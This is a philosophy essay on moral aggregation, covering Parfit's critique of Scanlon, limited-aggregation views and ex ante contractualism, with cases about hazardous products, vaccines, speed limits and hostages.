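In the first case, a utilitarian would treat the others if there were more than ten of them, since eleven people would together avoid 110 days of pain. Parfit expects most of us to treat Blue instead. The restriction gives the same result, because Blue's complaint about 100 days is stronger than anyone else's complaint about ten.

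In the second case, the restriction still favours Blue. Treating everyone would leave Blue with 90 days of pain that the doctors could have prevented, while treating only Blue would leave each of the others with ten such days. Parfit thinks this verdict is clearly false when there are many other people. In the third case, Blue could complain of losing 35 years by living to 35 instead of 70, and each of the others could complain of losing only five. Strict contractualism therefore requires giving Blue 40 more years rather than giving Blue and a million other people five more years each.

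Parfit, who calls the patient Jack in this version, thinks it would be better to treat everyone even if there were only six others. Treating all seven would give them 35 more years in total, fewer than the 40 Jack would gain if he alone were treated. A utilitarian would treat only Jack, so Parfit disagrees with both utilitarians and strict contractualists.

Parfit compares the first case with the other two. In all three, the doctors can do a lot for Blue or a little for each person in the group, but only in the first does Blue start out worse off. Parfit concludes that this is why we favour Blue there. He thinks the utilitarians' mistake is to believe that it doesn't matter who gets the benefits, not to add them up. He recommends that Scanlon drop the restriction and instead hold that people have stronger claims the worse off they are.

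The third case is a very strong objection to the strict restriction. Scanlon already accepted that being worse off can strengthen a claim, but this doesn't help him when everyone would otherwise die at 30. Some contractualists might accept the verdict, or say that two severe losses can support equally strong complaints even if one is slightly larger. The second reply is fairly plausible when one person faces a hundred years of agony and a million people face a hundred years minus a day, but much less so when the losses are 35 years and five years.

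Parfit's alternative has trouble with Jones's case, however. It gives Jones's claim extra weight because he is far worse off than the viewers, but enough viewers can still outweigh it, just as enough users could outweigh the known victims. Parfit doesn't seem to want to give anyone a claim that no number could outweigh. In a case where Jack would die at 30 and the others at 70, Parfit finds it fairly plausible to give Jack 40 more years rather than give twenty others five more each, but too extreme to do so however many others there are. He stresses that five years is a *significant* benefit for each person, and one might add up only significant benefits, as some intermediate views do. But then Jones would be protected partly by a ban on adding up trivial benefits, and not only by priority for the worse off.

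Scanlon replied in 2011 that contractualism would demand much more of people without the restriction. That is a reason to keep the restriction, but it doesn't make the answer in the third case any easier to believe. More recently, Scanlon has said that he is inclined to agree with Parfit about the worse off. He still insists that grounds for rejecting a principle must be one person's own, but his new argument might support Parfit's answer. Suppose that seven losses of five years counterbalance one loss of 35. If there are at least eight people besides Blue, the losses of seven counterbalance Blue's reason, and the eighth can reject the principle of treating only Blue. But Scanlon admits that he knows of no satisfactory general account of when many smaller burdens outweigh a greater one.

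### A product that kills 100 known people

In the known-victims version of the running example, suppose again that each of the ten million users gains the equivalent of five hours of life. Each victim can object to a principle that permits the product because they would lose forty years, while each user can object to a principle that forbids it because they would lose five hours. The victim's complaint is about 70,000 times as large, and this ratio would be the same if the product had a billion users. On Scanlon's original view, the product is therefore wrong even though its total benefits exceed its total harms, and premise (4) of the benefit-outweighs-harm defence is false.

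The same reasoning would forbid a product that killed one person. But unlike Taurek, Scanlon can also tell a regulator to prefer a plant that kills one person to a plant that kills 100 others, if some version of the tie-breaking argument works. A critic of the product needs both conclusions, that more deaths can outweigh fewer and that no number of five-hour gains can outweigh a death.

The comparison must also include the alternatives. If a safeguard would save all 100 people but take away four of each user's five hours, the strongest complaint against requiring it is the loss of four hours. The manufacturer can't defend the unsafe product by pointing out how much people would lose under a total ban.

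The argument depends heavily on the benefit being small for *every* user. If the product also saves the lives of 200 users, each of them has as strong a complaint against a ban as a victim has against the product, and more users would be saved than victims killed. Scanlon could still object that people have a strong reason to want assurance that nobody will kill them to save others. He gives a similar reason why doctors may not let a patient die to transplant the patient's organs. But that objection, like Nozick's, depends on the difference between harming and not helping, and not just on the size of the complaints.

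A general principle against all products with known victims would also deprive each person of every such product over a lifetime, and the individualist restriction allows a person's own losses to be added together. Even so, a user would have to lose about 70,000 products like this one for the loss to be as great as a victim's, and that many products would kill seven million people.

Scanlon's revised view makes the verdict less secure. A victim must now consider the reasons of all ten million users. If those reasons counted in proportion to the time at stake, the users' total would again be larger, and no victim could reasonably reject the product. To avoid this, Scanlon has to say that a gain of five hours is irrelevant when weighed against somebody's life. That is easy to believe about five hours but much harder to believe about five years, and he has no general account of how large a gain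 must be to be relevant.

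## Limited aggregation: when smaller claims may be added up

Suppose a health service can either save one young adult from dying of appendicitis or save a number of others from becoming paraplegic. Many people think that if the number is large enough, the service should prevent the paraplegias. Now suppose the alternative is to spare people a mild headache for a day. Many of the same people think the service should save the young adult, however many headaches it could prevent. A utilitarian can't accept both judgements, because enough headaches add up to more harm than one death. Someone who always satisfies the strongest individual claim can't accept both either, because dying is worse for the young adult than paraplegia is for any of the others.

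Limited aggregation is the view that both judgements are correct. We may add up smaller claims against a larger one, but only if each is not too small compared with it. Alex Voorhoeve proposed a well-known version in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) and developed the reasoning behind it in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015). He reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students in London and members of a philosophy mailing list. About 64% accepted both judgements, 31% would save the young adult in both cases, and only 4% thought that either enough cases of paraplegia or enough headaches could outweigh the death. Voorhoeve warns that people interested in aggregation were probably overrepresented, so the survey is weak evidence of what others think.

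Some evidence also comes from politics. In 1990, officials in Oregon ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. They recommended capping teeth ahead of treating life-threatening appendicitis, and the public was outraged.

### The relevance test

Scanlon suggested in 1998 that lesser harms count against a greater harm if they are serious enough to be "relevant" to it, but he had no general account of how serious that is. Voorhoeve's procedure supplies one. In outline, it has four steps:

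1. Work out the strength of each person's claim, which depends on how much they would gain and how badly off they would otherwise be.
2. Find the strongest claim that competes with it.
3. Set the weaker claim aside if it is too weak by comparison.
4. Add up the claims that remain, giving more weight to stronger ones, and satisfy the larger total.

Voorhoeve tests whether a claim is strong enough to be relevant by imagining its holder choosing between it and a stranger's claim. The holder cares about themselves as much as morality permits, and about the stranger only as much as it requires. If they could put their own claim first, it is relevant. Someone about to become paraplegic may use their own medicine on themselves and let a stranger die, so claims against paraplegia are relevant. Claims against headaches are not, because no one may let a stranger die to cure their own headache.

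Frances Kamm has a similar principle, which Voorhoeve discusses in *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do* (2014). If each of us has a duty to bear a small loss to save someone's life, no number of these losses can outweigh the life. Lazar makes the thought more explicit in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, arguing that you can't claim a benefit at another person's expense if you would have had a duty to give it up for them. This is true of everyone who wants the benefit, so there are no claims to add.

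This is an attractive explanation, but Parfit's reply to Taurek suggests a difficulty. My permission to save my own arm rather than your life gives a bystander no reason to favour my arm, so it is unclear why it should affect what a health service does. Voorhoeve can answer that my permission only determines whether my claim may be added to others. The service's reason to help many paraplegics is that their well-being matters equally and there are many of them. That seems coherent, though anyone who thinks morality demands more of us will exclude more claims. John Halstead also complains that Voorhoeve designed the test to give the verdicts he wanted. Voorhoeve replies that principles and judgements about cases can support each other. That is fair, but it means that bad verdicts in other cases would count against his view.

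### Can a sore throat break a tie?

In one of Kamm's cases, you can save one person's life, or save a different person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks you should flip a coin. Bourguignon and Mossé, in *How to Count Sore Throats*, explain why somebody might agree. Without the sore throat, the two people in danger would have equal claims, and fairness would require giving each a 50% chance. If you automatically save the person whose rescue also cures the sore throat, the other loses that chance. No number of sore throats could outweigh a 50% chance of life, so curing one doesn't justify taking that chance away.

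This partly answers Doggett, who suspected that people call a loss "big enough" to break a tie only after deciding that it should. Bourguignon and Mossé's standard does not depend on that decision, because it lets a loss break a tie between two deaths if the loss is serious enough to weigh against a 50% chance of life. Some losses, such as Kamm's example of paralysis in one leg, may meet this standard even though no number of them could outweigh a whole life.

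The explanation has an odd consequence when more people need saving. If you can save only one person out of a million, a fair lottery gives each of them a one in a million chance. A sore throat might then be enough to decide whom to save, because each of the others loses only a tiny chance. Or letting it decide might be worse than before, because nearly a million people lose their fair chance instead of one. Bourguignon and Mossé leave both possibilities open.

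### From a death to headaches in small steps

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that once we let lesser harms outweigh a death, it is hard to stop before we reach headaches. It seems plausible that one death is less bad than some number of severe mutilations, that those mutilations are less bad than some larger number of broken ankles, and so on through sprained ankles to mild headaches. Norcross allows for more steps in between, but if there were only these four and each multiplied the number by a thousand, we would go from one death to a trillion headaches. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, one death is better than all those headaches.

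Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, gives a shorter argument that one death is better than five million people each having a moderate headache for a day. He argues that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one in a million risk of death, since we would expect five of them to die. But it is also better, he argues, for the five million to run that risk than for each of them to have the headache. Which step a limited aggregationist should reject depends on whether five million tiny risks count as five expected deaths or as five million weak complaints.

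Someone could block the longer chain by denying one of its steps, for example by holding that a single death is worse than any number of lesser harms. Norcross asks whether anyone can honestly believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every other sentient being in the universe. Denying a step lower in the chain is harder still, because neighbouring harms are so similar.

The other way is to deny transitivity, which Norcross finds even less plausible. But limited aggregationists need not deny it if their view is about whom to help rather than which outcomes are better. Tomlin shows that even a utilitarian should expect judgments about what one ought to choose to go in circles. Suppose you are giving a prize to A, B or C. Other people would be happiest if A won and least happy if C won, but losing to A would make C miserable, while losing to B would not. If only two candidates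 are available each time, a utilitarian might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. How C feels about losing depends on who else could win, and whether a headache counts may similarly depend on who else needs help.

This answer faces an objection. Voorhoeve imagines that you can prevent either a thousand paraplegias or the loss of a billion fingers, and supposes that you should save the fingers. You then learn that you could save someone's life instead. If lost fingers are too minor to count against a death, you must now prevent the paraplegias, although you still don't save the dying person. Critics ask how switching to the paraplegias shows any respect for that person.

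Voorhoeve compares this to a case involving a promise. You have a spare room, and you may refuse to take in a refugee because you would rather live alone. Then a friend asks to use the room, as you once promised. You can't break the promise just to keep your privacy, but you can break it to take in the refugee. So the friend's request rules out living alone, even if you end up housing the refugee instead of the friend. This seems a good reply, because the dying person could reasonably object to losing their life to save other people's fingers, but not to losing it to save a thousand people from paraplegia.

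### When more people join each side

In the cases so far, everyone in a group has had the same claim. Tomlin asks what happens when claims within a group differ. He assumes that preventing ten severe impairments outweighs preventing one death and that preventing ten mild impairments outweighs preventing one severe impairment, but that mild impairments don't count against a death.

Step 2 of Voorhoeve's procedure is then ambiguous. On one reading, we compare each claim with the strongest claim in the other group. Suppose one group contains a dying person and the other contains ten people facing severe impairment, whose combined claims only just outweigh the dying person's. Now one person facing mild impairment joins the dying person, and a billion such people join the ten. The one person's claim counts, because the strongest claim in the other group is only to avoid severe impairment. None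 of the billion people's claims count, because they are compared with a claim to avoid death. The one added claim could therefore require us to switch to the dying person's group, even though a billion equally strong claims were added to the other.

Alternatively, we might compare each claim with the strongest claim in either group. Suppose a lifeboat crew is on its way to save 100 people from mild impairment instead of ten people from severe impairment. The crew then learns that the 100 are with another person, who is dying. Mild impairments are too minor to count when compared with death, so the choice is now between preventing one death and preventing ten severe impairments. The ten impairments together outweigh the death, so the crew must turn around, even though it would have rescued the larger group if nobody in it had been dying.

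Tomlin tries two more rules and finds that they also fail. These results are much worse than the one about fingers, because nobody can defend them as showing respect for the dying person. They are a decisive objection to applying the relevance test once, at the start, and then adding up the claims that remain.

Joe Horton used problems of this kind to pose what he called a fatal dilemma for limited aggregation. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* presents it using lost limbs and fingers, but it also works with Tomlin's impairments. Suppose group A is one dying person, B is ten people facing severe impairment, C is 100 people facing severe impairment, and D is 2,000 people facing mild impairment.

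| Choice | Whom to save | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | B | Ten severe impairments outweigh a death |
| C or D | D | 2,000 mild impairments outweigh 100 severe ones |
| A or D | A | Mild impairments don't count against a death |
| B or C | C | 100 severe impairments outweigh ten |
| A and C together, or B and D together | ? | |

Saving B and D raises one problem, and saving A and C raises another. Suppose we save B and D because B outweighs A and D outweighs C. In a choice between A and D alone, we would have saved A. Adding C to A and B to D puts 100 people facing severe impairment on A's side and only ten on D's, yet we would switch to D's side. If we save A and C instead, we save two groups that would each have lost in a separate choice, A to B and C to D.

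Hart agrees that switching to D's side would be absurd, but thinks limited aggregationists can avoid it by matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. The ten severe impairments in B cancel ten of those in C. That leaves the dying person and 90 severe impairments against 2,000 mild ones. Mild impairments can't count against a death, so we save A and C. The same method seems to deal with Tomlin's cases. The lifeboat crew can match the 100 mild impairments with the ten severe ones, which leaves no claims competing with the dying person's.

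We cannot avoid the other horn of the dilemma, since the table also contains a pairing in which A and C both win. Whichever combination we choose, each of the two groups we do not save would have won in some pairing. Hart argues that this is tolerable. A football team whose players are each better than their opposite numbers can still lose to a team that plays better together. Claims can interact too, because combining the groups changes what each claim competes with. Matching similar claims also lets us give people better explanations, since it is easier to tell someone that we are saving others from the same impairment than from a milder one.

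Horton raises a further objection with a case in which you can press one of two buttons on your left, to save A or B, and one of two on your right, to save C or D. If you can't reach both sides at once, you seem to face two choices and should save B and then D. If your arms were slightly longer, you could make one combined choice and save A and C. Hart replies that the length of your arms makes no difference. If you are free to save B and C, you face two choices, however quickly you press the buttons. You face a single choice only if saving B commits you to saving D.

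That answers the example, but the result is still awkward for a regulator. Suppose one product kills a person and prevents ten severe impairments, and another causes 100 severe impairments and prevents 2,000 mild ones. Leaving aside the difference between harming and not helping, on this view the regulator should approve each product separately but reject a package containing both, even though the package has the same effects on the same people as the two separate approvals.

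### Many choices in a row

Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, points out that in real life we rarely know for certain what our choices will do. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses risk to argue that no version of limited aggregation is adequate and that we should accept full aggregation. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, takes the argument apart. With a billion people in place of Wu's "zillion", it goes like this:

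1. You may cure one person's headache even if this gives somebody else a one in a billion chance of death. We accept such risks when we drive to buy aspirin.
2. You walk down a corridor with a billion buttons. Each button cures a different person's headache and gives another person one ticket in a lottery with a billion tickets. At the end, someone draws a ticket, and its holder dies.
3. Each button is like the single cure in step 1, so you may press it. You may therefore press them all.
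4. Pressing them all cures a billion headaches and is certain to kill one person, which limited aggregation forbids.

Wu shows that the problem doesn't depend on risk. Suppose that 20 arms outweigh a life and 20 fingers outweigh an arm, but no number of fingers outweighs a life. You have three rescues to make, all involving different people:

| Day | Option you should choose | Option you should reject |
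|---|---|---|
| Monday | Save 40 arms | Save 2 lives |
| Tuesday | Save 1,600 fingers | Save 80 arms |
| Wednesday | Save 1 life | Save 3,200 fingers |

Each choice is correct by the stated rules. But by Wednesday evening you have saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, when you could have saved twice as many of each.

Wu replies that a series of correct choices need not add up to a correct whole. Suppose you could spare a hundred people an hour of great pain each by suffering for one more second. You would have to do it, however long you had already suffered. But morality surely can't require you to endure decades of agony, even though those decades are made up of such seconds.

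This is a good reason to doubt the step from "you may press each button" to "you may press them all". It helps less with the three rescues, because someone who knew the whole schedule on Sunday would have strong reason to choose differently. A limited aggregationist could treat the three days as one decision, but would then have to explain when separate choices count as one. MANCEPT Workshops' *Partial Aggregation* (2025), a call for papers for a conference panel in Manchester, still listed as an open question whether limited aggregation is consistent or collapses into one of its rivals. The original pair of judgements is probably more secure than any theory offered so far to explain them.

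### Which benefits count against a death

If those two judgements are even roughly right, a defender of a hazard has to show what *kind* of benefit it brings before saying how much. In the known-victims version of the running example, each user gains the equivalent of five hours of life, and would have to give that up if doing so could save a stranger. The ten million gains therefore don't count against the 100 deaths, even though their total is larger. Premise (4) is false because a favourable total may consist almost entirely of benefits that should not have been counted.

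The same test excludes modest rises in income and most convenience and entertainment, like the football match in Scanlon's example, but not cures for serious conditions or prevented deaths. If it takes a thousand prevented cases of paraplegia to outweigh one death, a product that killed 100 people would have to prevent more than 100,000 cases.

The test can also favor a hazardous product. If a vaccine prevents 100 deaths but gives ten million people a sore arm, the sore arms don't count against it, no matter how many there are.

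Small benefits can matter indirectly. Daniel Hausman objects that public health systems treat minor ailments without much complaint, which they apparently shouldn't do while other patients are dying. Voorhoeve replies that a cold occasionally turns into a dangerous lung infection, so treating enough colds will prevent some serious harm. Likewise, if incomes rise slightly for ten million people, a few may be able to afford an operation they need. But then the defender should estimate the number of operations and count those instead of the money. Money also matters more to poor people. A rise of $300 a year could give a strong claim to someone who lives on $600 but hardly any to someone who earns $60,000.

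Real products usually bring mixed benefits. Suppose this one also prevents 60 deaths among its users. By Hart's method, the 60 prevented deaths cancel 60 of the 100 victims' deaths, leaving 40 that the five-hour gains can't outweigh. If the product prevented exactly 100 deaths, the two sides would be tied, and by Bourguignon and Mossé's reasoning about sore throats, the small gains couldn't break the tie.

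Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, proposes a more modest version of limited aggregation, which gives a different answer. We must satisfy someone's claim if it is much stronger than the claim of anybody who competes with them. Otherwise we should bring about the best outcome, which may depend on the full total. Taken literally, this would make all ten million small gains count again as soon as the product saved one user's life, because each victim would then compete with somebody who had as much at stake. Under this rule, a manufacturer could make a lethal convenience acceptable by adding a feature that rescues one person. That seems far too easy, which is a reason to prefer a method like Hart's.

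Passing the relevance test is also not enough to justify a hazardous product, because Voorhoeve restricts his argument to harms with natural causes, whereas the product kills people. If we must not let someone die to spare others a headache, we presumably must not kill someone for that purpose either, so a defender of a hazard must at least pass the test. But we might be allowed to prevent 100,000 paraplegias instead of 100 deaths and still not be allowed to *cause* 100 deaths to prevent them.

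### Small benefits that last a lifetime

A technology might save each user ten minutes a day for fifty years. Each day's saving is trivial, but the total is about 3,000 hours, or four months. The separateness of persons doesn't prevent us from adding up these daily savings, because they all go to the same person. Each user would then be giving up four months of life, and it is much less clear that a person must sacrifice that much to save a stranger. If a person may keep the four months, the benefit passes the test and the number of users starts to matter.

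So it matters how much of an activity we judge at once. Suppose people may keep a year of their own life rather than save a stranger. A single product that gives each user five more hours of life fails the test. But a policy of permitting about 1,750 such products would give each user a year, so it would pass, even though it would kill about 175,000 people. The plain total would favour it too. A policy can pass even though every product it permits would fail, because each user's gains add up across products while each victim can die only once.

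Scanlon considers what living under a principle for many years would mean for each person, which gives a defender some support for judging the policy as a whole. But the 100 people whom the last product will kill can reply that each user would lose only five hours if that product were left out. This reply seems right when we can stop at any point and keep the earlier benefits. It is weaker when the benefits come as a single package, as they would if 100 people had to die building a system that then ran safely for fifty years. A defender who relies on lifetime benefits therefore has to show that people could not get most of them without most of the deaths.

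## Judging a risk by each person's prospects beforehand

If no number of small benefits can outweigh a death, it is hard to see how governments can let people drive, yet hardly anyone wants to ban driving. In any country with millions of cars, some people are sure to die on the roads next year, many of them killed by someone else making a routine trip, such as driving to the shops.

Norcross (1998), in *Speed Limits, Human Lives, and Convenience*, develops the point using speed limits. A lower limit would save lives, and its main drawback would be that a great many people would arrive slightly later. Few of us think governments must keep lowering the limit as long as that saves lives. Norcross concludes that we already trade lives for small benefits to many people, even if we deny that headaches can outweigh a death. Morris (2011) reports an estimate by Lee Friedman, Donald Hedeker and Elihu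 Richter that repealing the federal 55 mph limit in the United States in 1995 caused 12,545 deaths by 2005.

Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time, and James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes the dilemma this creates. If people may object based on what actually happens to them, somebody can object to most public policies, but if they may object based only on expected outcomes, contractualism starts to look like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. James chooses expected outcomes and argues that the resemblance is limited. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends a similar view, known as *ex ante* contractualism.

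### Discounting each complaint by its probability

On this view, we discount each person's complaint by the improbability of the harm, given what anyone can know at the time, and choose the policy whose strongest complaint is weakest. If one policy gives everybody better prospects than any alternative, nobody has a complaint against it, and we don't need to compare people at all. (The rule that we should choose such a policy is called the *ex ante* Pareto principle.)

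The 12,545 deaths from the higher speed limit amount to an average risk of about 1 in 22,000, since about 280 million people lived in the United States during that decade. If each person killed lost forty years of life, the average person lost about 16 hours of expected life, or 15 seconds a day. Someone who saved more than 15 seconds of driving a day, and valued that time as highly as extra life, had better prospects with the higher limit. Some people would value the time less, because they don't consider an hour in a car wasted, and people who seldom drive but often cross busy roads save little time while still bearing the risk. Still, for most people the trade is between their own time and their own safety, so we can tolerate these deaths without believing that many people's small conveniences, added together, outweigh somebody's life.

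The shared-risk version of the running example is simpler because every user gains five hours of life for an expected loss of about three and a half. Nobody has a complaint against permitting the product, while each user could complain that a ban would cost them an hour and a half. We don't use the number of users anywhere in this reasoning, and the answer would be the same for a thousand users or a billion. If the risk doubled to 1 in 50,000, each user would lose seven hours to gain five, and no number of users would make the product acceptable. (The all-or-nothing version also passes, because each person's prospects are the same whether the users would die separately or together.)

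It can be unclear how much driving we should consider at once. James Lenman suggested that governments need a stricter standard than individual drivers, because small risks to a large population make it certain that somebody will be hurt. Barbara Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, objects that this would have us approve of 40 mph when we think about one driver and insist on 25 mph when we think about everybody, although the driving is identical. The discrepancy mostly disappears if we look at prospects. Suppose a faster speed takes ten seconds off people's expected lives per trip but saves them twenty seconds of travel. Over 1,000 trips they lose 10,000 seconds and save 20,000, so the faster speed is worthwhile on either scale. Aaron James keeps part of Lenman's distinction for a different reason, which is that a regulator can know about a pattern of risk that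 one driver going to the shop cannot be expected to track.

### Three vaccines for a million children

Frick's main examples concern a virus that will kill a million young children unless we produce a vaccine. We can produce only one, and every child will get it. Rüger sets out three possibilities, which have descriptive names here:

| Vaccine | What happens to the children | Strongest complaint beforehand |
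|---|---|---|
| Partial | All survive, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs | Certain paralysis of one leg |
| Risky | Each child has a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, independently of the others | A 1 in 1,000 risk of death |
| Selective | 999,000 children stay healthy, but the vaccine does nothing for 1,000 identified children, who die | Certain death |

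Frick thinks we should choose the risky vaccine over the partial one, and the partial one over the selective one. We would expect 1,000 deaths from either the risky or the selective vaccine, so the number of deaths can't explain this ranking.

The argument for the risky vaccine starts by supposing that Clara is the only patient. Rüger scores full health as 10, life with one paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0. The partial vaccine gives Clara 8 for certain, while the risky one gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Clara would choose the risky vaccine. The same is true of every other child, so we can choose it for all of them by considering them one at a time. Whatever happens, we can tell each child, or each child's parents, that we did what was best for that child given what we knew.

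We can't give that explanation for choosing the selective vaccine. For each of the 1,000 doomed children, choosing it over the partial vaccine means losing a life worth 8, while each of the others gains only 2. We know who the doomed children are, and we can't tell them that we acted in their interest.

Frick rejects the objection that the risky vaccine is just as bad because some child is practically certain to die. He thinks this certainty can't strengthen the complaint of the child who does. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) explains the argument. If Clara were the only patient, took the risky vaccine and died, there would be no ground for complaint about the choice. It would be odd if there were one in the larger case merely because some other child would have died had Clara lived. Frick suspects that the objection relies on the possible deaths of other people, which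 the individualist restriction forbids. Rüger rejects Frick's conclusion but admits that he finds the single-child argument very seductive. The main alternative is to give the eventual victim a full-strength complaint after the event.

### Justifying every stage of a policy

If good prospects were enough to justify a policy, we would have to accept some terrible ones. Suppose a government picks 1,000 people at random from ten million and uses them, against their will, in lethal medical experiments that save 10,000 other people. Before the draw, the policy is ten times as likely to save any particular person as to kill them. Scanlon originally rejected *ex ante* reasoning because it seemed to allow policies like this. He has since changed his mind, and credits an early version of Frick's article.

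Frick adds what Suikkanen calls a decomposition test. Under this test, a policy that involves a series of acts at different times is acceptable only if the people carrying it out can justify each voluntary act to everyone at the time they perform it. When the doctors begin an experiment on an unwilling person, they can't justify it to that person by saying that the draw was fair.

Two ambulance policies from Frances Kamm, which Fried discusses, show why good prospects alone are not enough. In the first, a town lets its ambulance speed, which will save five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Kamm thinks the town may do this. In the second, the town commits in advance never to let the driver brake for a pedestrian if braking would cause five patients inside to die. It might do this by agreement or by fitting a device to the brakes. Kamm thinks this policy is clearly impermissible.

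A policy of speeding and a policy of not braking both improve each resident's prospects, since each resident is five times as likely to be one of the patients as to be the pedestrian. When the driver speeds up, nobody knows whether the ambulance will hit anyone, and speeding still improves every resident's prospects. But by the time the driver decides not to brake, there is a pedestrian in front of the ambulance who has nothing to gain from being run over. Lenman concludes more generally that if there is any time at which someone can't accept a policy, the policy is plausibly never acceptable.

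Fried finds this arbitrary. The Jane who agreed beforehand to save the larger group is as much Jane as the one who objects after finding herself in the smaller group. Fried thinks we need a separate argument for letting the later Jane overrule the earlier one, and suspects that our reaction reflects the emotional force of an imminent, visible death.

It seems reasonable to answer that whoever runs someone over owes that person a reason now, and that "you would have wanted this last year" is a very poor reason to kill someone who doesn't want it today. But later regret doesn't cancel every earlier bargain, since people whose houses never burn down can't demand their insurance premiums back. So the test needs some account of what people can't sign away in advance. James suggests that, in the case of forced medical experiments, our interest in controlling our own bodies might rule out appeals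 to the lives saved. A brake-locking device is another difficulty because nobody acts voluntarily at the moment of the collision. To rule out the device, we probably have to count fitting it as an act that deprives the future pedestrian of a rescue.

Under the stage-by-stage test, approving a product at the start doesn't settle what its maker may do later. Suppose a manufacturer sells the shared-risk product and then discovers that one batch will kill the 100 people who bought it. Their complaint is now about certain death rather than a 1 in 100,000 risk. The manufacturer has to warn them, even if ignoring such discoveries would have made the product slightly cheaper for everybody. Kamm makes a similar point about aspirin. It might be reasonable for each person to accept a small risk of dying from a rare disease so that researchers can work on headaches instead. But if someone is now dying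 of that disease and we can save them, it would be wrong to cure headaches instead.

### Is it cost-benefit analysis by another route?

Fried's larger objection is that judging prospects beforehand leads back to adding up benefits and harms across people. If nobody knows how a rule will affect them, and the benefits and dangers are spread evenly, each person will prefer the rule with the best expected result. Since everyone's expectations are alike, that will roughly be the rule with the best total. This is Harsanyi's reasoning, except that people here really don't know their fate, rather than imagining that they don't. In the shared-risk version, a contractualist and a cost-benefit analyst will therefore always agree. Fried accepts that they may have different reasons, but she is interested in whether they ever reach different decisions.

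Comparing total benefits and comparing each person's prospects give different rankings of the vaccines. On Rüger's scale, the partial vaccine gives the million children a total of 8 million, while the risky and selective vaccines each give an expected 9.99 million. A cost-benefit analyst who used only these totals would be indifferent between the risky and selective vaccines and would strongly prefer either to the partial one. Frick ranks the selective vaccine last. The two methods agree only when an option with a favourable total also gives each person good prospects.

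Fried knows that they can differ when some people face much greater dangers than others. She thinks such cases are exceptional for bodily harm, because we usually don't know whose risk differs from the average or can't act on that information systematically. That may be true of a new medicine, but it seems much less true of industrial hazards, since we often know who lives downwind of a smelter or works at a mine. Fried also guesses that contractualists will abandon their protection of the people most at risk whenever it becomes too expensive. Frick's own response to the case of a trapped miner, discussed below, gives that guess some support.

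James distinguishes "bad aggregation", which is characteristic of utilitarianism, from "good aggregation", which public officials can't do without. A road agency, for example, might compare total costs and benefits when it decides which junctions to rebuild. This could be justifiable to each road user if it improves their prospects over the years and they have no reasonable complaint about the risks they still run. The agency would then do the same calculation as a utilitarian, but its justification for using it would depend on conditions that a utilitarian doesn't recognise. If the agency always left the same village with a dangerous junction because few people lived there, the villagers could object to the method itself.

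Premise (4) of the benefit-outweighs-harm defence therefore comes out false on this view, even though many of the activities it permits are permissible.

### When a victim exists but nobody can name them

The view seems to make too much depend on whether we can identify the victims. In a case by Sophia Reibetanz, 100 labourers are about to work in a field that contains an unexploded mine. If you don't remove it, one of them will step on it and suffer a serious injury. You can remove it safely, but the bad weather will give you pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each labourer has a 1 in 100 chance of being injured, so each has a complaint one tenth as strong as yours. It seems to follow that you may leave the mine in place. If you knew which labourer would step on it, that person's complaint would be ten times as strong as yours, and you would have to remove it.

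James suggests treating this as an easy rescue, in which the substantial danger to each labourer defeats your appeal to a mild illness. This gives the right answer, but only because it stops discounting the labourers' complaints by the precise probability of harm. It also works less well when many more people each face a tiny risk.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discusses a case from Michael Otsuka. To stop a comet from spreading a deadly pathogen, a government must release a hazard over either Florida or California. If it chooses Florida, a resident, Bob Johnson, will lose a leg. If it chooses California, exactly one of 40 million people will die because of a rare genetic predisposition, but nobody knows who. Each Californian's risk of death is only 1 in 40 million, which is trivial compared with the certain loss of a leg. Yet most people would probably rather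 Bob lost a leg than someone else died.

Steuwer's solution is to give the complaint to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition". This particular person already exists, and releasing the hazard over California is certain to kill them. Their complaint is therefore against certain death, even though we don't know their name. Steuwer calls this view objective *ex ante* contractualism because it relies on the actual chances that people face, not on our uncertainty about who they are. In another version, a truly random roulette wheel picks the Californian. Nobody is doomed before it spins, and Steuwer would allow the government to choose California.

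This approach counts hidden victims while still judging a risk by each person's prospects, but it depends heavily on a fact that regulators often can't discover. The risky vaccine might fail at random, or it might fail because of some unknown feature of certain children's biology. On Steuwer's view, every child has a small complaint in the first case, while in the second some children have a complaint against certain death. Parents deciding whether to vaccinate would have no reason to care which it is. Frick treats the probabilities simply as measures of what we know, and denies that the distinction matters morally.

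#### Rüger's hostages

Rüger challenges Frick with a variant of the selective vaccine. We have tested all the children and know that the vaccine will fail for exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer fault has destroyed the list. As far as anyone can tell, every child again has a 1 in 1,000 risk, so by Frick's reasoning we may use the vaccine, though we could not when we had the list. Now suppose there are two such vaccines, each of which will fail for a different unknown 1,000 children. We pick one at random, and then somebody recovers its list. Rüger thinks it would be wrong to switch to the other vaccine then, since this would merely favour one group of 1,000 children over another.

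Rüger also describes a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the last box, the person inside will die. If he shoots at the other 25, which have thicker glass, debris will permanently disfigure the people inside, reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone. When you can see that Zeta is in the last box, a contractualist should tell him to shoot at the others, since Zeta's complaint is far stronger than anyone else's.

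Now suppose the boxes are opaque and neither you nor the hostages know who is in which. The expected well-being of each hostage is then

- (25/26 × 10) + (1/26 × 0) ≈ 9.62 if he shoots at the last box
- (1/26 × 10) + (25/26 × 9.5) ≈ 9.52 if he shoots at the other 25

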